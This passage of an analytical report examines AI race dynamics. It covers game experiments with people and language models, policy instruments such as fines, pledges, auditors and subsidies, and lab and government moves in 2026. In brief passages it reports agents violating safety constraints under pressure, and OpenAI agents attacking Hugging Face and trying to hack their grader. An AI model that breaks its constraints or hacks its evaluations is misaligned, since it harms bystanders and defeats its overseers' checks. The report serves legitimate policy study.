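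The rule that matters most for the finding about falling behind is that the risk applies only to winners. A player who expects to lose can play unsafe, earn 1.4 extra points per round and expect to avoid the risk. The same player might choose safe moves if an accident could also ruin the loser. Some of what looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be players choosing the moves that earn them more points, and the experiment did not measure fear separately from those choices.

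The experiment also gave every participant one rival and the same prize to win, so the results can't show how much unsafe play the rivalry caused. The extra 1.4 points would tempt even a player with no rival. A comparison group that developed the technology alone, or shared the prize equally whoever finished first, would help to measure the effect of rivalry.

A setback in the game also harmed no one outside it. People who cared little about their own £2 might have been more careful if a setback had also cost a stranger money. Companies also have investors, lawyers and safety teams, who may restrain a reckless manager or push a cautious one to hurry. Firms could well respond to rivals in the same way as individuals, but the percentages should differ.

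### Races that start unequal

Nobody seems to have repeated the safety race with people who start from unequal positions, or with three or more people. The nearest evidence on unequal starts comes from an experiment on patent races without a safety choice. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play ten two-player races each. The first to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20 units of money. In each round a player could buy nothing, 1 point for 0.2 units or 2 points for 0.8 units, and if both players invested, each got a bonus point. Some pairs started level, and in others one player began 2 or 4 points ahead.

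Players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind. In the longer races, they bought an average of 1.65 points per round when tied, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when following. About 95 percent of those who started ahead won. Pairs who started level wasted more of the money they could have earned together. In theory, a follower 2 or more points behind should have given up at once, but many kept investing. The general pattern still matches the old patent models, in which close rivals compete hardest.

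Falling behind thus made people try less in the patent race, while Fernández Domingos and Han argue that it made people take more risks in the AI race. The cost of catching up could explain the difference. In the patent race, a follower paid for its effort and got nothing back if it lost, whereas in the AI race the fast option earned more in every round and put a player's money at risk only if that player won. A lab that has to buy more chips to catch up resembles the patent follower. A lab that can catch up by cancelling tests is more like the follower in the AI race, except that its untested system might cause an accident even if the lab loses.

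Equality may also make cooperation easier. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which rivals could choose to research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI labs behaved the same way, an agreement among equals would be easiest to reach early and most likely to fail just before a breakthrough.

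Role-playing exercises allow for more players and more kinds of decision. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore how advanced AI might develop. The paper relies on the judgments of three senior facilitators and does not compare groups who played under different rules. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its players' choices are not neutral evidence of how decision-makers behave.

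### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had language models play the two-player race and extended it to groups of up to five. They compared seven model endpoints, which are specific model versions that companies offer to users. Each race was between copies of the same model. The table gives the share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds and the fact about the race that best predicted later moves.

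| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

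GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people responded mainly to their rivals, while GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded to them. People also varied far more than most of the models. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play. The human participants used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

Claude Opus 5 had the most orderly policy. It almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, and its average unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it also played safe at 60 percent. At each level, this choice gives a pair the highest expected score. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, two unsafe players expect 61.2 points each, while two safe players expect 59. The policy could reflect good reasoning about the game, but this outcome is also much easier to achieve against a copy of oneself, which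 will make the same choice, than against a rival that may choose differently.

In groups of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, as the theory of larger races would suggest it should. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone plays safe, each player earns 1 point per round with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five, because more companies share the same market.

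### Why these runs reveal little about firms

A model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 41 questions about the rules and the state of the race, asked in various forms. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff correctly 17 percent of the time. Sensible-looking play therefore proves little about understanding. The seven newer models in the table did not take this test, so it doesn't show how well they understood the race.

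Wording also affected play. The researchers presented the race to Qwen through eight stories with the same rules, and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Qwen's share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story, but the story affected its play only when P meant safe. Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves can't be interpreted as a strategy.

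An instruction about character could outweigh every other factor for the language models. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, unsafe play differed by about 5 points between those who had chosen the safest gambles and those who had chosen the riskiest. A researcher could therefore make the simulated companies reckless or careful by changing a sentence in the prompt.

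The models also had no money to lose and no owners to answer to, so their moves are much better evidence about AI agents than about the firms that build them. Agents may also compromise safety without a rival. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) found that language-model agents violated safety constraints when they couldn't reach their goal otherwise, and that stronger reasoning made this worse because the models used it to justify the violation.

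## Which rules work in which kind of race

The laboratory race suggested that the risk to developers themselves may do little to slow them down, but governments and rivals can also change how fast careless work is, what it earns and who checks it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists the choice among such interventions as an open question, and the evidence for every intervention below comes from models.

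### How much speed a penalty must take away

The 100-round race with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6 is in the dilemma zone. Safe work spreads in a short race when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). Rearranging this shows how small the speed advantage would have to be:

s < 1/(3(1 − p_r)).

At a risk of 0.6 the limit is 0.83, so careless work would have to be slower than careful work. But the formula holds only for speeds above 1, where the careless developer finishes first. The result therefore shows that any lead the careless developer keeps is too large, but 0.83 is not an exact target.

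The table shows what happens if a regulator slows every careless developer. The figures include only the prize per round, and two safe developers get 50 each in every row.

| Speed of unsafe work | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Unsafe work |
| 1.2 | 48 | 0 | 24 | Unsafe work |
| 1.01 | 40.4 | 0 | 20.2 | Unsafe work |
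| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 | Safe work |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 18 | Safe work |

Even a 1 percent lead lets a careless developer take the whole prize from a careful one. A penalty that removes only part of the lead can still help, because below a speed of 1.25 a developer no longer gains by being careless when its rival is careful. The race is then a coordination game, and inspections might be enough to keep developers careful if they already are. But for safe work to spread through a careless industry, the regulator has to remove the whole lead. Since it can't measure the lead exactly, it should aim to make careless work slower than careful work.

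At higher risks a small lead is tolerable. If the risk is 0.7, safe work spreads once the lead is below 11 percent.

### Rivals who punish each other

Developers might also impose the penalty themselves. In their follow-up to the basic model, Han and colleagues add a developer that always takes precautions and punishes any rival that skipped them in the previous round. Punishment slows the rival for the next round, but it also slows the punisher. A company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research with it.

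If punishment costs both sides the same amount of speed, x, the careless developer stays ahead and still wins, only later. The race now lasts r = (W − x)/(s − x) rounds, and punishers are risk-dominant over careless developers when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

In the example, the race has to last more than 200 rounds, which requires a cut of just over 1.0. The punisher then makes no progress, while its rival moves at about half the normal speed of a safe developer. The rival still wins the 10,000 prize, but over 200 rounds that is only 50 per round, or 20 after allowing for the risk of disaster. A cut of 1.5 or more stops both developers and eliminates the whole dilemma zone.

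Han and colleagues point out that in most social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the target, whereas here even very inefficient punishment helps. But this result depends on scoring developers by the round. A developer that cares about its total winnings loses nothing by winning late, so at a risk of 0.6, an equal cut would not deter it unless the cut stopped the race altogether.

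Punishment works differently when it slows the punisher only a little. Suppose it takes 0.3 from the punisher's speed and 1 from the rival's. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins after about 142 rounds and gets 70 per round. When the risk is above about 7 percent, that is more than each of two careless developers gets. Punishers are risk-dominant at every level of risk. This kind of punishment also lets a developer win the prize by slowing its rival. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies could slow competitors for bad reasons, for instance with cyberattacks, but in their model only careful developers do it, and only to careless ones.

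### Over-regulation, and why a fine may avoid it

If punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, it also spreads where developers would be better off without it. At a risk of 0.2, two careless developers each get 60 per round from the prize and two careful ones each get 50, yet punishers take over. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A public regulator that slows every careless developer causes the same problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares speed cuts of 1 and 0.5. The smaller cut did less harm at low risk but also less good in the dilemma zone.

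They conclude that a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage before it imposed sanctions. This is true of speed penalties but not necessarily of fines. Suppose that every careless developer pays a fine of F per round, measured in units of B/W, whether or not a disaster happens. Leaving out the small market earnings, safe work spreads when

1/2 > 3(1 − p_r)s/2 − 2F.

If F is 1/2, the condition becomes p_r > 1 − 1/s, which holds exactly when developers do better if all of them are safe. In the example, a fine of 50 per round would end careless work at a risk of 0.6 but not at 0.2. The regulator would need to know only the size of the prize and how long a careful race would take, not the risk or the speed advantage. The fine works because it equals the share of the prize that a careless developer takes from a careful rival. If careless work is worth more than that, developers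 pay the fine and continue.

The fine would be hard to set and collect in practice. If inspectors find only half of the careless work, the fine has to double. Developers in the example earn about 2 per round before anyone wins, so they couldn't pay a fine of 50 until the race was over. A developer ruined by a disaster couldn't pay at all. If only surviving developers paid, the right fine would be 75, and it would depend on the speed advantage again. To cover harm to outsiders as well, the fine would have to include the expected damage, so the regulator would need to estimate the risk.

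### Helping careful developers

Rewards work in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues model a careful developer that speeds up other careful developers at some cost to its own speed, for example by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. Such rewarders are risk-dominant over careless developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s),

where the gain is the speed that the recipient adds and the cost is the speed that the giver loses. In the example, the gain has to exceed the cost by 0.8. Two rewarders would then each move at 1.8, faster than a careless developer.

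Rewarders never become common, because careful developers who accept help and give none do better. The population tends to cycle. Careless developers replace careful ones, rewarders replace careless ones, and careful developers who give no help replace rewarders. Rewarders still bring back careful work in each cycle. If the population also contains punishers, the punishers displace the rewarders, since they too accept help without returning it.

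In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces careless work at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when both the giver's loss and the recipient's gain are large, such as a loss of 1.5 and a gain of 3. But rewards don't cause over-regulation at low risk, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. They favour sanctions for products known to be risky, such as new aircraft and medicines.

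A government could avoid the free-riding by paying for the rewards itself. As with penalties, at a risk of 0.6, careless work still spreads if the help closes only part of the speed gap. If public support raised the speed of careful work to 1.5, two careful developers would get 75 per round from the prize with no risk of disaster, and careless work would have no advantage at any level of risk. Public money can pay for testers and equipment, but it can't speed up every test, because some dangers appear only after months of use.

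### Pledges that somebody enforces

With voluntary commitments, the developers decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. In the model of Han and colleagues, two developers can agree before a race to take precautions throughout. The agreement holds only if both sign. There are five kinds of developer:

| Developer | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful with other signers, and slows any that break the pledge; careless with developers that refuse to sign |
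| Passive signer | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Careful refuser | No | Always careful |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |

Nobody punishes an open risk-taker, but signers also skip precautions against it because it refused to sign. It still takes the whole prize against a careful refuser, but gets only (1 − p_r)s/2, in units of B/W, against everyone else. Enforcers get this same amount against open risk-takers but 1/2 against each other, so they do better when p_r > 1 − 1/s, which is again the threshold above which developers do better if all are safe. At a risk of 0.6, two enforcers get 50 each from the prize, while two open risk-takers, or an enforcer and an open risk-taker, get 30 each. At a risk of 0.2, these amounts are 50 and 60, so developers do better if they refuse to sign.

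Han and colleagues see pledges as a way to avoid over-regulation because nobody has to estimate the risk for a regulator. Developers settle on strategies by copying whoever earns more. In the simulations, open risk-takers are most common at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and careful refusers at higher risks.

Conditional safety was useless in a short race because retaliation came too late. Pledges also solve this problem, because a rival that refuses to sign reveals its intentions before the race begins.

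All of this depends on enforcement. If nobody punishes cheats, a cheat gets 60 against an honest signer, who gets nothing, and the race is the original prisoner's dilemma. Under weak enforcement, where punishing a cheat reduces each side's speed by 0.5, cheats still beat enforcers at any risk below about 0.72. Enforcement can also fade, since signers who don't punish do just as well as enforcers until cheats appear. An outside institution that punishes only broken pledges removes this weakness, and Han and colleagues found that it produced similar results.

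The model covers only pairs of developers. In a group of five, one refusal could release the other four from their precautions. The labs' own safety policies might have a similar effect, because they make exceptions for when rivals are careless. Pledges also give signers no reason to consider anyone else's losses. If outsiders lose ten times a safe developer's winnings in a disaster, universal safety is better overall when the risk is above 0.04, but developers in the example gain by refusing at any risk up to 0.33, a gap that pledges can't close.

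Han and colleagues contrast their scheme with the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise in advance to share any enormous profit with society. They argue that their own scheme needs only ordinary contracts. Another weakness of the clause is that, in a short race, giving away half of the prize would halve the payoffs of both careful and careless work. This wouldn't change which one spreads unless ordinary sales came to outweigh the remaining half.

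### Auditors who stop looking

Pledges and fines both need someone to detect careless work. One proposal is a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private auditor to show that it meets them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds such auditors to the basic race. A thorough auditor detects careless work 60 percent of the time but loses 1 per company audited before any government payment. A lax auditor breaks even and detects nothing. A careless company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a careful one.

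In the model, the government can pay auditors in two ways. A bounty rewards an auditor only for catching unsafe work. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe work. The table gives an auditor's profit per company when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
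|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only with a thorough auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails in every row. At this size, it doesn't cover the cost of thorough work even when every company is careless, but a larger bounty would fail too. Companies can see which auditors are thorough and behave well in front of them, so thorough auditors find nothing to report and earn no bounty. They then become lax, and the companies become careless again.

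The vigilant incentive instead pays for deterrence, which makes thorough auditing worthwhile in the last row, where an auditor's effort changes what companies do. In the example race, with a risk of 0.6, thorough auditing then makes careful work the better choice against either kind of rival. But if companies become careful regardless of who audits them, auditors save money by being less thorough, and careless work can return.

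Auditors also stop checking thoroughly when companies would be careless regardless of audits. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage because it mostly happens where the risk is low or the speed advantage is large, and a rule would harm developers more than it helped them. A government inspectorate with the same detection rate would end careless development throughout the dilemma zone, but it would also punish useful risk-taking elsewhere. A payment above about 2.8 would have the same drawback, because it would keep auditors thorough even where they deterred nobody.

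The weak point is the government's ability to check the auditors. Bova and colleagues say that it must be able to monitor AI companies independently, and they calculate payoffs as if it discovers every violation that a lax auditor misses. But a government that could find even most of these violations would already have much of the expertise it hoped to buy. If it found only half of them, a lax auditor would keep 0.6 on average, three times what a thorough one makes, and the payment would have to exceed 2 for the thorough auditor to make more.

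Across a wide range of speeds and risks, developers' behaviour came closest to what was best for them as a group at a detection rate of about 0.6, so a higher rate can leave them worse off. Bova and colleagues note that over-regulation stops being an important concern once disasters do enough harm to outsiders. In a race for a large prize, auditing has to affect speed to work well. The auditors in Bova and colleagues' model slow the companies they catch, whereas Gan found that audits achieved much less than a common speed limit when labs could still choose their own speed.

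### Users who stop checking

Customers could provide another check by refusing unsafe products. *Trust AI Regulation?* examines this with populations of users, developers and regulators who each copy their more successful peers. In the basic model, regulators earn the same income whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs money, so they never enforce the rules, however severe the penalties. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers produces cycles, as the bounty might. Enforcement makes developers careful, which leaves regulators with no one to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe work returns.

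Users can break the cycle if they adopt AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator in the model gets 4 in funding when users adopt the technology, and nothing when they don't. If enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator that neglects it loses far more than it saves, and the population settles on careful developers, active regulators and trusting users. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, regulators stop enforcing, and cautious users may then miss out on products that would have benefited them despite the risk. The paper recommends building up public expertise in testing AI and telling users which regulators are reliable.

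This assumes that users know which regulators do their job. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models checking as something that lowers a user's payoff, and defines trust as checking less often. Each user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. The developer gets 4 per round from a user who adopts its product, minus 0.5 if it works safely or a penalty of 0.1 if it sells an unsafe product. It therefore makes 3.5 per round with a safe product and 3.9 with an unsafe one if the user never checks. If the user checks and leaves after one bad experience, the unsafe product brings in an average of only 0.39 per round over the ten rounds.

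By these figures, about 11 percent of users have to check to keep a developer honest, and their checking protects everyone else. But each user saves money by leaving the checking to others. Bashir and colleagues found that developers stayed safe when checking was cheap. When a check cost 0.5, users cycled between checking and not checking. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe work, and users then abandoned the technology.

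A penalty above 0.5 would make safe work more profitable than unsafe work even if no user ever checked. However, the model applies the penalty to every unsafe product that somebody adopts, which assumes that the regulator catches them all. Bashir and colleagues advise combining meaningful penalties with cheap checks.

Neither of these models includes a race between developers, and *Trust AI Regulation?* acknowledges this about its own model. In the basic race model, users who reject unsafe products would reduce a careless developer's market earnings, just as a higher chance of detection would. This can decide a long race. But in the 100-round race, the whole market is worth 4 per round and the prize is worth 100 per round, so a boycott that did not reduce the prize would hardly matter.

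### The price of computing power

Governments and cloud companies can also influence a race through the price of chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Higher performance improves a firm's chance of winning. The effect of a price change depends on three numbers: α and β, the rates at which safety and performance grow with the computing power spent on each, and θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

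For identical firms, dearer computing power makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the limit is 1, and every firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds that a firm avoids disaster improve by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. A tax on chips therefore helps when θ is 1.5 but does harm when θ is 0.5, because it then reduces useful safety work. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety improves with computing power in the same regular way as performance. They cite some evidence from AI safety benchmarks, but this is a weak basis for estimating how more computing power would affect the risk of a catastrophe.

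A very large subsidy to one firm can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the firm gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk. Similarly, in the basic model, a lead protects a careful lab only if no careless rival can overtake it.

Choosing which firm to subsidise is also difficult. If performance makes safety much harder to achieve, Jensen and colleagues recommend subsidising the more productive firm, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners on safety. If performance makes safety only slightly harder, or easier, helping the weaker firm may be better. Subsidising the firm that takes safety more seriously usually works if it is much more concerned than its rivals, but often backfires if it is only somewhat more concerned. Every lab that wanted the money would have a reason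 to claim that it was the most concerned. Like fixing the hubs of a network as safe, the policy also relies on one dominant company staying careful after it has won.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What it changes | What its designer needs to know | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed penalty | Speed of careless work | Disaster risk, speed advantage and who is careless | Leaves a small lead, or stops useful risk-taking |
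| Fine | Earnings from careless work | Size of the prize and who is careless | Developers can't pay before they win or after a disaster |
| Reward | Speed of careful work | Speed advantage and who is careful | Closes only part of the gap |
| Enforced pledge | What developers know about a rival before the race | Who has broken a pledge | Cheats sign if enforcement is weak, and outsiders' losses don't count |
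| Private auditors | Chance of detection, and speed afterwards | What the auditors have missed | Auditors relax when they find nothing or nobody checks them |
| Informed users | Market earnings of unsafe products | Which regulators and products are reliable | Users leave the checking to others, and a large prize outweighs sales |
| Price of computing power | Resources for both speed and safety | Whether safety work keeps up with performance | Dearer chips reduce safety work as well |
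| Subsidy for one firm | Distance between the leader and its rivals | Which firm is more productive or careful, and by how much | A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous |

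## The AI industry in 2026 measured against the models

By the end of 2026, companies and governments were trying several of these instruments in a real race. The models' predictions for that race depend on how many developers are competing, how evenly matched they are and how much the winner stands to gain.

### Two leaders almost level

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared the two leading developers in November and called the frontier a two-horse race.

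| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score of best model | 174 | 174 |
| Sales, at an annual rate | $81 billion | About $70 billion |
| Value of the company | About $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | $895 billion | $750 billion |

A wider count includes five developers, since Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also train large general-purpose models. Equal scores don't prove that the leaders are exactly level. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the uncertainty range for the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4.

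Public models also reveal only part of each company's position. In December Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

In the basic model, extra resources protect a careful leader only if it moves faster with precautions than its rival does without them. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are 19 percent larger than OpenAI's. If speed rose in proportion to these commitments, a careful Anthropic could stay ahead if skipping precautions made OpenAI 10 percent faster, but not if it made OpenAI 50 percent faster.

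The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Their developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models last summer, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while denying that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights. If distillation works well, a leader can't build a long lead by racing, because part of its progress goes to its followers.

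### Shared backers, suppliers and staff

The leading companies compete with one another but depend on the same few backers and suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, announced that it would also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. The same month, Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips while competing with it.

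AI companies also share customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security records that the Department of War has agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

An investor with equal stakes in two rival labs would not care which one won, and would want both to be careful whenever that raised their combined payoff. In practice the stakes are unequal, and minority investors don't decide how long a lab tests its models. Suppliers and large customers have more direct power because they can refuse to deal with a careless lab, as the demanding players could in the ultimatum game.

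The labs also compete for staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic benefits from this story, but the account describes a reward for caution that the race models leave out.

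The frontier labs still look like a small well-mixed group, in which each lab competes with all the others. The hubs, the companies with the most connections, are the labs' suppliers. The models' assumption of equal resources fits the two leading labs fairly well, but the assumption of a hundred players who imitate one another does not, because two companies that can watch each other's releases have good reason to plan ahead.

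### Probably a short race

We can use Parekh's figures to check roughly whether the prize outweighs market earnings, as it does in a short race. The two leaders together sell about $151 billion a year and are worth about $2.45 trillion. If we treat that value as the prize, a three-year race has a prize of about $820 billion a year, more than five times the sales. In the 100-round example with a disaster risk of 0.6, safe work became risk-dominant only once the prize per round fell to about 1.1 times market earnings. For the two leaders, the race would have to last about 15 years to reach that ratio.

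The true prize may be smaller, because a company's value includes the ordinary sales that investors expect. If sales grew tenfold and the prize did not, a three-year race would count as a long race at a risk of 0.6, but would still barely count as a short one at 0.2. If there is no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, because profits in that model depend on the size of the lead.

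Faster recent progress makes a short race more likely. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

### A petition for brakes

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the top labs agree to pause or slow their work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

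akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. Willison counted 1,324 a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They made no promises about their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

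That reason does not show that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, because slowing down alone hurts a lab just as much in the coordination game. A public statement by more than a thousand insiders could help if each lab would hold back once it was sure the others would too, since the statement could make the labs more confident of that. It changes nothing for a lab that would race ahead anyway, until somebody penalizes racing.

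### What Anthropic has promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because recent progress had been so fast and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded the agents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

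Damage on that scale would fall mostly on people outside the race, but it is smaller than the prize. If the speed advantage were 1.5, each leader could expect $1.2 trillion from a safe race, and a disaster cost outsiders $300 billion, the risk at which universal safety becomes better overall would fall only from 0.33 to 0.31. Most of the case for caution therefore depends on the larger disasters that Amodei expects if capabilities keep growing without better safeguards.

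He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

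Anthropic has committed only to the first step, and it did so unilaterally. Evaluators had started work by November. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of transparency before deployment, but the commitment lets outsiders watch only one lab and does not slow that lab down.

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI without people in control), and slower development at the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them and hoped to "formalize" these steps over time. Until it does, the company can reverse those steps. Its six-week pause in pretraining slowed it down, but the pause was temporary and did not bind other companies.

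In the November essay, Amodei also admits a difficulty with leading by example. He thinks a company can do more to move rivals towards good practice if it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab can therefore use the same argument to justify both caution and racing.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, between the two essays, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and adds that the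 White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president nevertheless praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing.

The Accord could make it more likely that someone notices careless work at the six companies. But in the model of Bova and colleagues, private auditors stayed thorough only while the government checked on them. The Accord also lets each lab choose its own speed, and Gan found that audits then achieve much less than a common speed limit would.

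### A limit on how well models predict

Limits on speed need something to measure. In November Pachocki proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and act as an assistant.

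Pachocki published OpenAI's scores along with the proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing where competitors stand makes a race between two teams more dangerous. This knowledge is safer if labs can use it to respond to each other's moves, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

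On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab has to show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit.

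This is close to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as the safety threshold does. But in that model everybody knows where the threshold is, and a firm that races can expect its rival to respond. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They point out that a lab can make its model look less capable than it is. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, yet it could be very capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones are possible. If a lab cut the probability its model gave to one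 word in a hundred by a factor of 100 million, perplexity would rise by 20 percent, from 5 to 6, for example.

A second difficulty is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. A lab that broke the limit after six months could apply six months of unused discoveries at once, so the temptation to leave the agreement would grow the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit this research too, but argue that even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

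Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it is easy to game. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's concern that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

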